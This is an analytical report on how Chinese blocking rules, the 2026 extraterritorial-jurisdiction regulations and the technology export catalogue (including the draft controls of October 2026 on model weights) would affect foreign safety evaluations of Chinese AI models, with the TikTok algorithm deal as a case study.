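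The DiDi review is the best evidence that approval under these articles can be obtained. Chinese officials released about nine in ten documents, even though the case concerned the Chinese government's own conduct, and the process took no more than the ten months between the plaintiffs' request and the court's order. But ten months is far too long for a test before a model's release. If the same pattern held for an AI developer, officials would probably release most technical documents and withhold the developer's correspondence with the CAC.

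No American court has yet applied the articles to the records of an AI model, but one may soon have to. In 2026 a US court allowed Disney and two other film studios to sue the companies behind the Chinese AI developer MiniMax, one of which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that the claims cover the use of the studios' characters in training and in the model's output. To prove the training claim, the studios will probably ask for training data, and the Shanghai company will have a strong reason to invoke Article 36.

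### Has China punished anyone for complying?

None of these cases produced an example of a penalty for sending data to a foreign court. In *Cadence*, the Chinese law experts on both sides knew of no penalty for sending personal information to one. A year later, the defendants in *Owen* could not cite one either. DiDi warned of severe criminal liability, then largely complied with an order to have a witness testify. The judge noted in March 2025 that DiDi had not reported any resulting hardship.

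This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chinese authorities do not publish every penalty and companies such as DiDi asked for permission first. In the early cases, the experts were also discussing laws less than a year or two old. TLB reported little sign of China enforcing its privacy law at home, but that is no longer true after the Ctrip fine. However, that fine was for an ordinary business transfer, and the public record shows no company punished for answering a foreign court. A developer that refuses a foreign request because of Article 36 is therefore citing a real prohibition, but it is uncertain whether China would enforce it.

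### The 2026 regulations

In April 2026 the State Council added broader regulations. Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) reproduces the main articles. Under Article 6 the Ministry of Justice, with other agencies, decides whether a foreign measure is "improper". It considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the conduct it covers has an appropriate connection to the foreign country, and whether it harms the interests of China or its citizens and companies. The ministry may then publish its finding. No organisation or individual may carry out or help carry out an improper measure, but Chinese citizens and organisations can apply to the ministry for permission to comply within a stated scope.

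CISTEC, a Japanese centre for research on export controls, translated the remaining articles into Japanese in *『中国反外国不当域外管轄条例』の公布・施行* (2026). The articles let officials inspect the premises of anyone suspected of helping and issue orders prohibiting compliance. Chinese companies harmed by someone else's compliance can sue for damages. A company that defies a prohibition order risks fines, exclusion from government contracts, and a ban on sending data abroad or receiving it from abroad. The data ban would be severe for an AI developer with foreign customers.

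China can put foreigners who promote or take part in an improper measure on a list of "malicious entities". The consequences include visa bans, frozen assets and a ban on receiving data from anyone in China. A European university that tested a Chinese model for the AI Office could in theory be listed, and would then also lose its research ties with China.

Under Article 19, if other laws have specific rules on data security or judicial assistance, those rules apply. Article 36 of the Data Security Law therefore still applies to data stored in China, and permission from the Ministry of Justice under the new regulations would not necessarily replace approval under that law.

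### Nuctech and JD.com

The Ministry of Justice has used the regulations twice against the EU, both times over the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, a law against foreign state aid that distorts competition in Europe. The first case began in April 2024, when Commission inspectors visited Nuctech's offices in Poland and the Netherlands and asked for access to staff mailboxes used in Europe but stored on servers in China. The EU's courts twice refused Nuctech's request to suspend the demand, Simmons & Simmons reports, because Chinese fines would be only financial harm and the company had not shown that anything worse was likely. China responded on 15 May 2026 with its first finding under the new regulations. The ministry accused the Commission of "wantonly demanding" broad and unnecessary information, according to *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as "Unjustified"*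 (Laprévote, Kaniecki and colleagues, 2026).

The second finding came on 19 August 2026 and concerned the retailer JD.com, which wanted to buy the German electronics chain Ceconomy. The Commission had opened an in-depth investigation of the purchase on 28 May. The finding, reprinted by Shenzhen's Commerce Development Promotion Centre (2026) in *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报*, covers only the cross-border investigative practices that the EU used on Chinese entities in that case, and does not declare the Foreign Subsidies Regulation as a whole improper. Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson again complained of demands for broad and unnecessary information located in China, and threatened countermeasures if the EU persisted.

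The Commission nevertheless completed its investigation and, on 3 November, approved the purchase subject to commitments. It had found that JD.com received Chinese subsidies liable to distort the EU's market, according to The Brussels Times' *EU clears JD.com's takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk* (2026). This was the first Chinese acquisition approved after an in-depth investigation of this kind. Chinese experts quoted in Liu's *EU's approval of JD.com-Ceconomy acquisition shows dialogue works* (2026) took the approval as a sign that the two sides can settle such disputes by talking. It is unclear how much information JD.com supplied after the finding, or whether the Ministry of Justice gave it permission.

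### What the finding means for compulsory model evaluations

The JD.com finding is limited to one investigation under another law, so it does not stop the AI Office from evaluating a Chinese model, but it shows how China could respond. The ministry acted less than three months after the in-depth investigation began. A response that fast could interrupt an evaluation involving several rounds of questions.

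A strong connection to Europe would not protect the AI Office's requests from Chinese objections. JD.com was buying a German company, yet the ministry objected because of the information the Commission wanted. On that reasoning, the ministry would probably not object if the AI Office questioned a model through the API that European customers already use. It would be much more likely to object to a demand for source code or training data, since both are in China and the ministry alone decides how much of them is "necessary". China is therefore most likely to prohibit the evaluations that the AI Office would find most informative.

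If that happened, the developer would face a European fine for refusing and Chinese penalties for complying. It could apply for permission in Beijing, negotiate a narrower test in Brussels or leave the European market. Leaving would do little for safety if the weights were already public, because European users could keep running copies. The EU's courts have so far shown little sympathy for companies in this position. Simmons & Simmons expects their final ruling in the Nuctech case to affect other fields in which the Commission investigates remotely, possibly including AI law.

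A voluntary test avoids most of these restrictions. A safety institute that asks for access and accepts a refusal is not exercising jurisdiction, so the 2026 regulations do not prohibit its request. The AI Office could also ask informally, but it would still be an enforcement body, so Article 36 would apply to any data stored in China.

### The Chinese justification

The Ministry of Justice presents the regulations as a defence. In answers to journalists that CISTEC translated, it accused unnamed Western countries of repeatedly applying their own laws to Chinese citizens and companies. It said that many countries use prohibition orders against such "long-arm jurisdiction" and that China had studied their practice. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media commentary account, cites American threats to punish Chinese banks that handle payments for Iranian oil as an example. It argues that China's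 earlier countermeasures were mostly about trade and that companies also needed protection in data security and judicial assistance.

For data, Chinese discussions usually draw a comparison with the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities, with the proper legal order, compel communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if it is stored abroad. In its 2020 Global Initiative on Data Security, China took the position that a government that needs data from another country for law enforcement should go through judicial assistance or an agreement between the two states. Article 36 puts this position into law. The United States has a similar barrier. The Stored Communications Act generally bars American providers from giving the contents of users' messages to foreign governments, and the CLOUD Act lifts that ban only for countries that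 sign an agreement with Washington.

European law has even closer parallels. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court judgment or administrative decision demanding personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement. France has restricted the disclosure of commercial and technical documents for foreign proceedings since 1968. The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, and lets them recover damages and apply for an exemption. The Chinese regulations contain all three kinds of provision.

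Chinese and EU law both restrict compliance with foreign demands, but Chinese law gives officials more discretion. The EU's Blocking Statute applies only to the foreign laws listed in its annex, so a company can check whether a demand is covered. Article 48 of the GDPR leaves other legal grounds for a transfer available. The Chinese regulations can apply to any foreign measure that the Ministry of Justice judges improper, and Article 36 of the Data Security Law makes no exception for harmless data. China also claims the right to regulate conduct abroad that has an "appropriate" connection to China, so it objects only to how other states use such powers.

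Where both countries claim authority over the same conduct, Article 4 of the regulations suggests resolving the conflict through a treaty, diplomacy or consultation between the agencies concerned. China and the United States settled their dispute over audit papers through such negotiations in 2022, and an AI regulator that wanted records from Beijing would probably have to negotiate too.

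## What did China's 2020 export controls on algorithms restrict?

Since August 2020, China's export catalogue has restricted several AI technologies, including the kind of algorithm that selects videos for TikTok's users. The catalogue applies to listed technology whoever the foreign recipient is, whereas the blocking provisions apply only when a foreign authority wants data. The long dispute over TikTok's sale shows how China uses these entries, and it led to an arrangement in which an American company inspects source code that originated with a Chinese developer.

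### The entries of August 2020

China issued the catalogue in 1998 and amended it in 2001 and 2008, according to the law firm White & Case. MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the next revision on 28 August 2020. It removed nine technologies, added 23 and changed the details of 21 others, according to *浅析我国的技术出口管理制度* (Han Kun Law Offices, 2020). Most of the changes were unrelated to AI. For example, the revision removed caffeine production and added cashmere goat breeding.

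CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology* (2020) translates the new AI technologies, which all appear as items 17 to 21 under an existing entry for information processing. Three are fairly narrow, covering speech synthesis, the automated scoring of spoken language, and the grading of scanned or photographed exam papers. Item 18 is "artificial intelligence (AI) interactive interface technology", with speech recognition, microphone arrays, voice activation and "interactive understanding technology" as examples. Item 21 is just "personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis", with no examples or technical threshold, so it covers a small online shop's recommendation system as well as TikTok's.

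All five are in the restricted part of the catalogue, not the prohibited part. The title of Slator's *China Bans Export of Certain Language Technologies* is therefore misleading, although the article correctly describes the list as not an outright ban.

The revision came while ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was negotiating a forced sale of the app to American buyers. Earlier that month, the Trump administration had announced a ban on American transactions with TikTok. One day after the revision, the state news agency Xinhua quoted Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, who thought that items 18 and 21 might cover ByteDance's technology. CSET's translators took this as a sign that the Chinese government was moving towards blocking the sale, but added that quoting an academic instead of an official left it the option of allowing the sale.

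MOFCOM described the revision as routine and not aimed at any company, according to *No bias in tech export curbs* (Zhong, 2020). On the same day, it confirmed its right to approve or block sales of technology abroad, according to Fortune's *Beijing confirms it has the right to make or break TikTok* (2020). The ministry had consulted the public on a draft in 2018, well before the TikTok dispute, which gives its account some support. The consultation shows that the revision as a whole was not improvised, but it does not show when officials decided to add the entry on recommendation algorithms.

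### How a company gets a licence

An exporter of restricted technology needs two documents, a letter of intent and then the licence itself. The commerce department of the exporter's province decides on both, and for the first it works with the province's science department. A developer in Beijing therefore applies to the city's commerce bureau. The procedure comes from measures that China's Ministry of Commerce issued with the Ministry of Science and Technology in 2009:

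1. If the technology is a state secret, the exporter first obtains clearance under the secrecy rules.
2. The exporter applies to the provincial commerce department, which forwards the file to the science department within five working days.
3. The science department has experts examine the technology and reports back within 15 working days of receiving the application. The commerce department reviews the effect on trade and decides within 30 working days of the original application.
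4. If the answer is yes, the exporter receives a letter of intent, valid for three years. Only then may it hold substantive negotiations with the foreign party or make binding promises.
5. The exporter signs the contract and submits it with a list of the technical materials that will leave China. The commerce department checks that the contract is genuine and decides on the licence within 15 working days. The contract takes effect when the department issues the licence.

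The two decisions can take 45 working days, or nine weeks, plus the time for negotiations in between. This is only somewhat faster than the CAC's security assessment. If the exporter later wants to change what it exports, it must repeat the procedure, so a foreign institute that found something suspicious in one component of a model and asked to see another could face a second wait.

The reviewers consider whether the export endangers national security, whether it fits China's policies on trade, science and industry, and whether it would help to sell Chinese equipment and high-tech products. In *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の実務上のポイント*, a guide for Japan's trade-promotion agency, the law firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto (2021) concludes that such broad criteria give officials wide discretion, which they may use to allow some exports. Qiao-Franco and colleagues find that in research and higher education, China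 has avoided blanket export controls in favour of flexible tools that preserve openness where the government wants it.

None of the criteria concerns whether the technology is safe for its users. But one criterion in the trade review is whether the export is consistent with China's international commitments, so an AI testing agreement signed by China would be relevant to the decision.

The ban on early negotiations makes a safety test hard to arrange, because the developer is supposed to have its letter of intent before substantive talks begin, but it has to discuss in detail with the testing institute which parts of the model the institute will see. Companies involved in mergers face the same problem. According to Han Kun, they usually reach a preliminary agreement first and deal with the technology export afterwards, because the rules don't make clear whether the whole transaction needs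 prior permission.

Under Article 43 of the State Council's regulations on technology trade, a company that exports restricted technology without a licence loses its illegal income and pays a fine of one to five times that amount. A developer would earn nothing from a free safety test, so this fine would have little effect. More seriously, the developer could lose the right to conduct foreign trade or be prosecuted for smuggling, illegal business operations or leaking state secrets. A company that is refused a licence can ask for an administrative review or sue.

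### What counts as an export

Article 2 of the State Council's *Administrative Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Technology Import* (2020) defines technology export, in the English version, as the transfer of technology out of China "by way of trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation". The article lists assigning or licensing patents, assigning technical secrets, providing technical services and transferring technology by other means. MOFCOM's guidelines for companies use much the same list, according to the summary in China Justice Observer's *China Issues Guidelines on Enterprises Technology Import & Export* (2021).

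Selling an algorithm clearly counts as a transfer, and so does licensing one, even though the Chinese owner keeps its rights. Technical services could include an engineer in Beijing teaching a foreign team to retrain a recommendation system. Disclosing source code for inspection is not on the list, and lawyers could argue either way. Someone who reads the code may learn the secrets in it, which looks like a transfer by other means. But an inspector who may not copy or use the code has received no right to the technology, and would learn much less from a few days of supervised reading than from having the files.

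According to Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, the regulations are written for contracts between a Chinese exporter and a foreign recipient, with officials approving each stage from negotiation to performance. A written testing agreement between a developer and a safety institute might qualify as "technical cooperation", but an inspection without a commercial or cooperative purpose fits the definition less well. The Export Control Law, which mainly covers dual-use items, has no such limit.

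Han Kun also finds the regulations ambiguous about whose technology they cover. Most practitioners think an export occurs when a Chinese party transfers technology to a foreign one. Read literally, the definition could instead cover any technology that originates in China and goes abroad, whoever owns it. Under the first reading, a Singapore subsidiary that received an algorithm from its Beijing parent years ago could probably show it to a British institute without a new licence, though the original transfer to Singapore may have needed one under either reading.

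### TikTok's algorithm, 2020 to 2026

In mid-September 2020, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN cited sources saying that ByteDance would not give TikTok's source code to any American buyer (*ByteDance not to sell TikTok's U.S. operations to Microsoft or Oracle*, 2020). A week later, ByteDance had a provisional deal for Oracle and Walmart to buy up to 20 per cent of a new company, TikTok Global. ByteDance said in a Chinese-language statement that the plan did not transfer any algorithms or technology, though Oracle could check the source code of the American app (The Nation, *TikTok says Oracle can review its source code*, 2020).

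A few days later, ByteDance nevertheless applied for a technology-export licence, Qu reported in the South China Morning Post. MOFCOM confirmed that Beijing's commerce bureau had received the application and would handle it according to law (CGTN, *MOFCOM*, 2020). ByteDance may have applied as a precaution, or the deal may have involved more technology than the company's statement suggested. The bureau's 30-working-day review period would have ended in November. No decision became public, and the parties never completed the deal.

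A 2024 US law required TikTok to separate from ByteDance and end any cooperation with it on the recommendation algorithm in order to keep operating in the United States. The export catalogue allowed Beijing to stop ByteDance from handing over that algorithm, so either government could block a deal that the other would accept.

China and the United States reached a compromise over TikTok in Madrid in September 2025. Wang Jingtao, deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), announced a basic consensus that included a licence to use the app's algorithm. He added that the Chinese government would "examine and approve" technology exports and the licensing of intellectual property, CGTN (2025) reported. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group that analysed the Chinese statements, cites an investor who described a "licensing deal" as Beijing's bottom line.

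The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, began work in January 2026. Under the terms described in Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX hold 15 per cent each, and ByteDance holds 19.9 per cent. The joint venture retrains, tests and updates the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and keeps the algorithm in Oracle's cloud in the United States. Fortune (2026) notes that this closely resembles a plan ByteDance proposed years earlier.

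The announcement did not make clear who owns the algorithm. In a December memo, TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, wrote that ByteDance would retain the intellectual property and license it to the joint venture for a fee, according to *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) by the consultancy Trivium China. Trivium concludes that ByteDance gave up little.

It is not known whether Beijing issued a formal export licence. *TikTok launches joint venture to maintain US operations* (So, 2026) reports, relying on the Wall Street Journal, that both governments approved the deal. A month earlier, MOFCOM had said publicly only that it hoped the companies would find a solution that complied with Chinese law (*China, US reach consensus on resolving TikTok issue*, TVB News, 2025). Neither the ministry nor Beijing's commerce bureau has published a licence or its conditions. A licence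 may still exist, because the 2009 measures require provinces to report their approvals to MOFCOM but not to publish them. Given Wang's statement, Beijing most likely approved the export of a restricted algorithm in some form, which would make the restriction a way to bargain over terms rather than a permanent barrier.

Americans disagree about how much of ByteDance's technology the joint venture still uses. The US Justice Department decided that officials could have the app on government devices, partly because the joint venture is revising the algorithm. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) explains this decision and takes its facts from a letter by the joint venture's own general counsel. Investors in TikTok's competitors, who are challenging the deal in court, allege that a deep "operational relationship" with ByteDance continues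 (*Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026)). Lawfare had already asked why the deal would need intense monitoring of the algorithm if no such relationship existed.

When engineers in the United States retrain ByteDance's algorithm on American data, the resulting weights are created there, so they are not exported from China. If ByteDance sends improved code from Beijing, that new transfer needs approval under Chinese law unless the existing licence covers it.

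### Oracle's review of the source code

Under the 2026 deal, the joint venture reviews and validates the source code on an ongoing basis with Oracle's help. This inspection is much longer and deeper than any that a safety institute has done of a Chinese language model. But Oracle is looking for security flaws and hidden ways for data to leave the system, while a safety institute would be looking for dangerous abilities. Those depend on the model's weights, so reading source code would reveal little about them.

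ByteDance's statement of September 2020 contains the clearest Chinese argument that such a review is lawful. The company distinguished inspection from transfer and pointed out that Microsoft had opened a centre in Beijing in 2016 where Chinese experts could examine its code. The comparison is politically useful because it presents the review as something China itself had asked of foreign companies. It has less legal force because Microsoft's code was not subject to Chinese export control.

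No Chinese authority has publicly endorsed or rejected ByteDance's distinction. ByteDance's own licence application slightly weakens the distinction, but the application's contents are secret, so the public cannot tell whether it covered the code review. The final arrangement does not settle the matter either, because Oracle now reviews the code under a deal that Beijing approved, and that approval may cover the review even if inspection counts as an export. Oracle is also a part-owner and the cloud provider, so its review is part of an ordinary investment contract. A government institute that asked ByteDance to show it the same code without such a deal would have no clear precedent.

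### The revisions of 2023 and 2025

MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology revised the catalogue again in December 2023 and July 2025, with little effect on AI. The 2023 revision shortened the list, restricted exports of lidar (the laser sensors that many self-driving cars use) and prohibited exports of techniques for cloning and gene-editing human cells. The 2025 revision dealt mainly with battery materials and processing metals such as lithium. Speech synthesis and personalised recommendation stayed on the list. Neither revision added large language models, although Chinese chatbots had become internationally competitive by 2025.

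### Do the 2020 entries cover language models?

The phrase "interactive understanding technology" in item 18 is the best argument that the 2020 controls cover chatbots, but it more naturally means working out what a spoken command asks for. The entry's other examples are all parts of a voice assistant, such as a smart speaker that wakes up when it hears its name. The broader reading is possible because a chatbot is also interactive and interprets what users type, and the list of examples ends with "etc." Slator also lists text prediction among the newly restricted technologies, which sounds very much like a language model, since these models work by predicting the next word. In CSET's translation, however, text prediction appears only as a component of speech synthesis.

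Some language models include listed technology. A model that speaks contains speech synthesis, and a chatbot that chooses products or news for each user may contain a recommendation system. Developers of these products would have reason to ask the commerce bureau before handing over weights or code. The narrower reading of the catalogue is more convincing for a model that only reads and writes text. The October 2026 draft supports that reading, because the ministries would have had less need to add large models if the catalogue already covered them.

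For a tester, a listed technology requires the nine-week procedure, while registering a contract for an unlisted one takes three working days. That contract is valid even before it is registered.

There is no public record of the 2020 entries stopping or delaying a safety test of a language model. They do not restrict hosted access, because a tester who receives a model's answers does not receive the technology that produced them. They have also not stopped Chinese developers from publishing weights. Alibaba has even released speech-synthesis models, which item 17 covers much more clearly than it covers chatbots.

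The entries would matter more to researchers examining a recommendation algorithm itself, for example to find out whether it promotes political content or keeps children watching. Outsiders can create test accounts and record what the system shows them, but they would need its code or weights to establish why it shows that content. For a text model, the entries mainly give a reluctant developer an excuse not to share weights. The developer can cite "interactive understanding", and the 2009 measures give a foreign institute no procedure for asking the authorities whether the developer is right.

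## What would the draft controls of October 2026 do to the transfer of model weights?

The latest draft of the export catalogue names large AI models directly, so developers would no longer have to ask whether "interactive understanding" covers a chatbot. MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued it on 16 October 2026 as Announcement No. 48. China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, with public comment open until 15 November. It also requires companies, with immediate effect, to register before they export any of the 40. A developer that wants to send listed weights abroad today must register, but does not yet need the licence that the draft would require.

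### The registration duty already in force

Companies register on a MOFCOM website. Four events trigger the duty:

- a transfer of ownership to someone abroad, for example through the sale of intellectual property;
- a licence that lets someone abroad use technology held in China;
- a change that puts the technology's owner or controller in foreign hands;
- any other case in which MOFCOM demands registration.

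Lending weights to a safety institute for a month of tests would most likely count as a licence for use abroad, even if the institute paid nothing. The developer would have to register the export and state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price. MOFCOM would therefore learn which foreign government was about to receive which model. The duty to register would also cover exports that have begun but are not complete, such as when a developer signed a testing agreement in September and planned to send the weights in December.

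The announcement mentions no review, waiting period or grounds for refusal. China's Ministry of Commerce told journalists that the purpose is to find out what companies want to export and to guard against risks. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. On the wording alone, a developer could register a private transfer and send the weights the next day, if no other law prevented it. Few developers would do so when sending an unreleased model to a foreign government. The ministry invites companies to consult it about difficulties, and a cautious developer would do that before sending the weights.

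Registration remains compulsory until the revised catalogue takes effect. The announcement gives no effective date, and no final version appears to have been published by early December. The ministries took about two years to turn their 2018 draft into the revision of August 2020, so the temporary arrangement could last for some time.

### Which models and tools the draft covers

The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26. Some of the AI entries depend on the data that went into a model, and others on its size, capability or use.

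The draft would prohibit the export of a large model that has trained on core data and then provides services, Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reports. If the data was important but not core, the model would need a licence. *"中国AI禁令"是怎么回事* (2026), a defence of the draft by the state-media commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, says that neither rule depends on the model's size. A small model trained on a region's classified hospital records could therefore need a licence even if a much larger one trained on public web pages did not.

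The entry on important data has a 0.1 per cent exception, presumably for models whose training data contains no more than that share of important data. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) could then include 30 billion tokens of important data, so a few stray documents would not bring it under the rule.

These entries bring the vague term "important data" into trade law. The data rules excuse a developer when no authority has identified the data as important, but it is unclear whether commerce officials would do the same. A foreign institute could not tell by testing a model whether the entries cover it, because only the developer knows what data went into it.

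Another entry covers weights, checkpoints and source code, whatever the training data. According to Yuyuan Tantian, it applies to models that meet any one of three thresholds: more than 10^26 FLOP of computation, more than 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), or abilities that place the model among the world's top ten. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports that the draft restricts models with more than 2 trillion parameters.

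The draft would restrict the export of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, if they exceed a certain performance level. It would prohibit the export of agents built specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Other entries cover the design of AI chips and the fast links between chips in large clusters, and would affect data-centre inspections more than model testing.

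Two cybersecurity entries in the draft bear on the work of a safety institute. They would prohibit exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding vulnerabilities. Almost any good coding model can do some of both. But if the entries covered every such model, the thresholds for large models would have little purpose, so the more natural reading is that the entries cover systems built for these tasks. China's Ministry of Commerce calls the prohibited technology "AI-driven" in one answer and "autonomously" AI-driven in another. The second description would exclude a model that writes malware only when a person tells it to.

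A developer can reduce the risk by not sharing its own attack tools with foreign testers. Many developers build software that lets a model attack practice targets, so that they can measure its abilities before release. A Chinese developer that gave a foreign institute this software along with the model might be exporting vulnerability-discovery technology, or even malicious-code technology, for which no licence is available. An institute that connects its own software to the model through an API avoids this problem.

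### Computation, size and rank

Engineers estimate the computation in a training run with a simple formula:

computation = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to adjust the parameters. Only active parameters count because many large models are divided into parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The inactive parts take up storage but add almost nothing to the computation.

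Suppose a hypothetical model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and is trained on 30 trillion tokens. By the formula, its training compute is 6 × (50 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12), or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about one-eleventh of the threshold, which the developer would need 333 trillion tokens to reach. But the model's weights would need a licence anyway, because it has more than 2 trillion parameters.

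A model with the opposite design can fall below the size threshold but reach the computation threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters, all active, on 50 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The draft would restrict this model too, although it has only a fifth of the parameters that the size threshold requires.

The formula leaves out later training by trial and error, failed runs and the computation other models use to produce training text. It is unclear how much of this MOFCOM would count. This makes no difference for the assumed model, because even three times the estimate would be only 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips and have good reason to build models with few active parameters, so a rule based on computation alone would miss many of their largest models.

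The two thresholds also affect checkpoints differently. A model's parameter count stays the same throughout training, so every checkpoint of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model would exceed the size threshold, even one from the first day. Computation accumulates as training proceeds, so the 400-billion-parameter model would reach 10^26 FLOP only after about 42 trillion of its 50 trillion tokens. If officials counted only the computation up to each checkpoint, a tester who wanted to see when a dangerous ability appeared could receive most of the series without a licence. They might instead apply the finished model's total to every checkpoint, which would restrict the whole series.

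The global-rank test is the hardest to apply. Yuyuan Tantian does not say which ranking counts, and different benchmarks put different models in the top ten. A model's rank also falls as competitors release better ones, and MOFCOM promises to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue. The weights of a strong model might therefore fall outside the controls within a year of its release. That would not help with testing before release, when a leading developer's newest model is most likely to be in the top ten.

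### Which tests would need a licence

For a model above one of the thresholds, the rules would work roughly as follows. The middle column gives the most likely reading of the registration duty.

| What the tester would use or receive | Now | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Answers through an API, app or website | No registration | Outside the controls |
| Weights that are already public | No registration | Outside the controls |
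| Weights of a new open release | Developer registers | Automatic licence |
| Model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Developer registers if it licenses the model to a foreign company, such as a subsidiary | Automatic licence possible |
| Private copy of unreleased weights | Developer registers | Ordinary licence, unless an exemption applies |
| Weights of a model trained on core data | Developer registers | Prohibited |

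Hosted access is the clearest case. China's Ministry of Commerce says that offering a restricted model to users abroad through an API, an app, a web page or online software does not count as exporting technology. The ministry does not distinguish between customers and testers, or between the ordinary version of a model and one without safeguards. A developer could therefore probably switch off the safeguards and let an institute in London test the model on servers in Beijing.

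Two kinds of hosted access are less certain to be allowed. The ministry's statement mentions only restricted models, so it is unclear whether foreigners may use a model trained on core data. The statement also does not cover testers who receive more than the model's answers. Retraining a model remotely leaves the weights in China, but detailed records of the model's internal activity might reveal enough about its design to count as restricted technology.

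Lightweight versions that run on a user's own device are outside the controls as well. An institute could receive one but would learn little about the full model, because compression can remove the abilities the institute is looking for.

Sending restricted weights to computers abroad is an export, whoever runs the computers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) likewise reports that the proposals cover overseas deployment but not API access. A developer that gave an institute a private copy of an unreleased model would therefore need a licence unless an exemption applied. MOFCOM lists several cases that qualify for an automatic licence or similar relief, but foreign evaluation is not one of them.

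Of the activities the exemption covers, joint research and development that uses resources abroad comes closest to foreign testing. An institute could offer its computers and staff for a shared project, such as one on methods for detecting backdoors. But the exemption fits an ordinary evaluation badly, because an institute that judges a model is supposed to be independent of the developer. The more the two work as partners, the less weight other governments give the result.

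International standard-setting also qualifies. This category might cover a trial in which several institutes run the same test on the same weights to agree on a method, but it is unlikely to cover a test of whether a particular model is dangerous. MOFCOM also promises extra support for technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, if the exports serve capacity building, shared technology or common rules. Only institutes in member states could use this category, and they could argue that testing serves all three purposes.

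The most practical route is to use the draft's relief for overseas deployments whose risks the developer can control, such as those on its own cloud. A Chinese developer with servers in Singapore could put the weights there under an automatic licence and let the institute test them without copying anything. But the institute would have to trust the developer's machines and could not easily check that they held the model the developer planned to release.

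MOFCOM's list of cases ends with the Chinese word for "and so on", so officials could add evaluation without changing the principle of the rules. For restricted biomedical technologies, the relief extends to public-health emergencies and humanitarian aid. MOFCOM mentions no equivalent for AI, so if a Chinese model caused a serious incident abroad, a foreign institute that needed unpublished weights to investigate would still need an ordinary licence.

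Under the draft, a developer could publish its weights to the whole world with a simple filing, but would have to go through the nine-week procedure to give them to a single safety institute. This makes some sense as trade policy, because an unpublished model is a valuable secret and a private copy gives one foreign party an advantage that publication would give to everybody. It is hard to defend as safety policy, because the institute would receive the weights to look for dangers before anyone else could exploit them. A developer that planned to publish within nine weeks would have no reason to apply, so the institute would wait and download the model when everyone else did.

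### From the July consultations to the first registrations

The draft controls treat open release more mildly than early reports suggested. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says that the closed-door talks on limiting foreign access took place in June 2026 and also involved the state planning agency. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and no official text existed at the time.

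According to two people involved, MOFCOM consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about limiting transfers of key training data and foreign users' downloads of model weights. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* adds that overseas customers could still have used the models. Fortune (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says the discussions covered limits on both closed and open models. The participants also considered restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups and treating the leak or theft of such technology as a possible national-security offence.

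By October the proposed limit on downloads had become an automatic licence. Companies may have helped bring this about. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng, who took part in the consultations, told Yuyuan Tantian that the technical limits in the AI entries had changed over several months as the industry developed, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. Yuyuan Tantian was defending the policy, so it had reason to stress that the government had listened. But the July reports support the lawyers' account, because the companies named in them had much to lose from a ban on foreign downloads.

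The first registrations came within a week. Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and licensing abroad. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reported the same news late on 22 October but cited Yuyuan Tantian, so it is not independent confirmation. Cailianshe's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reported that MiniMax's registration covered "some" recently released and forthcoming models, for open release and licensing abroad.

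MiniMax's case suggests that a company can register models before it finishes them, which would help an institute plan tests in advance. But the announcement lets a company combine several technologies in one registration only if it exports them to the same recipient at the same time. A developer that sent an institute one model in March and another in June would normally have to register twice. None of the reports says whether the registered models exceeded a threshold, or whether any of the transfers was for safety testing.

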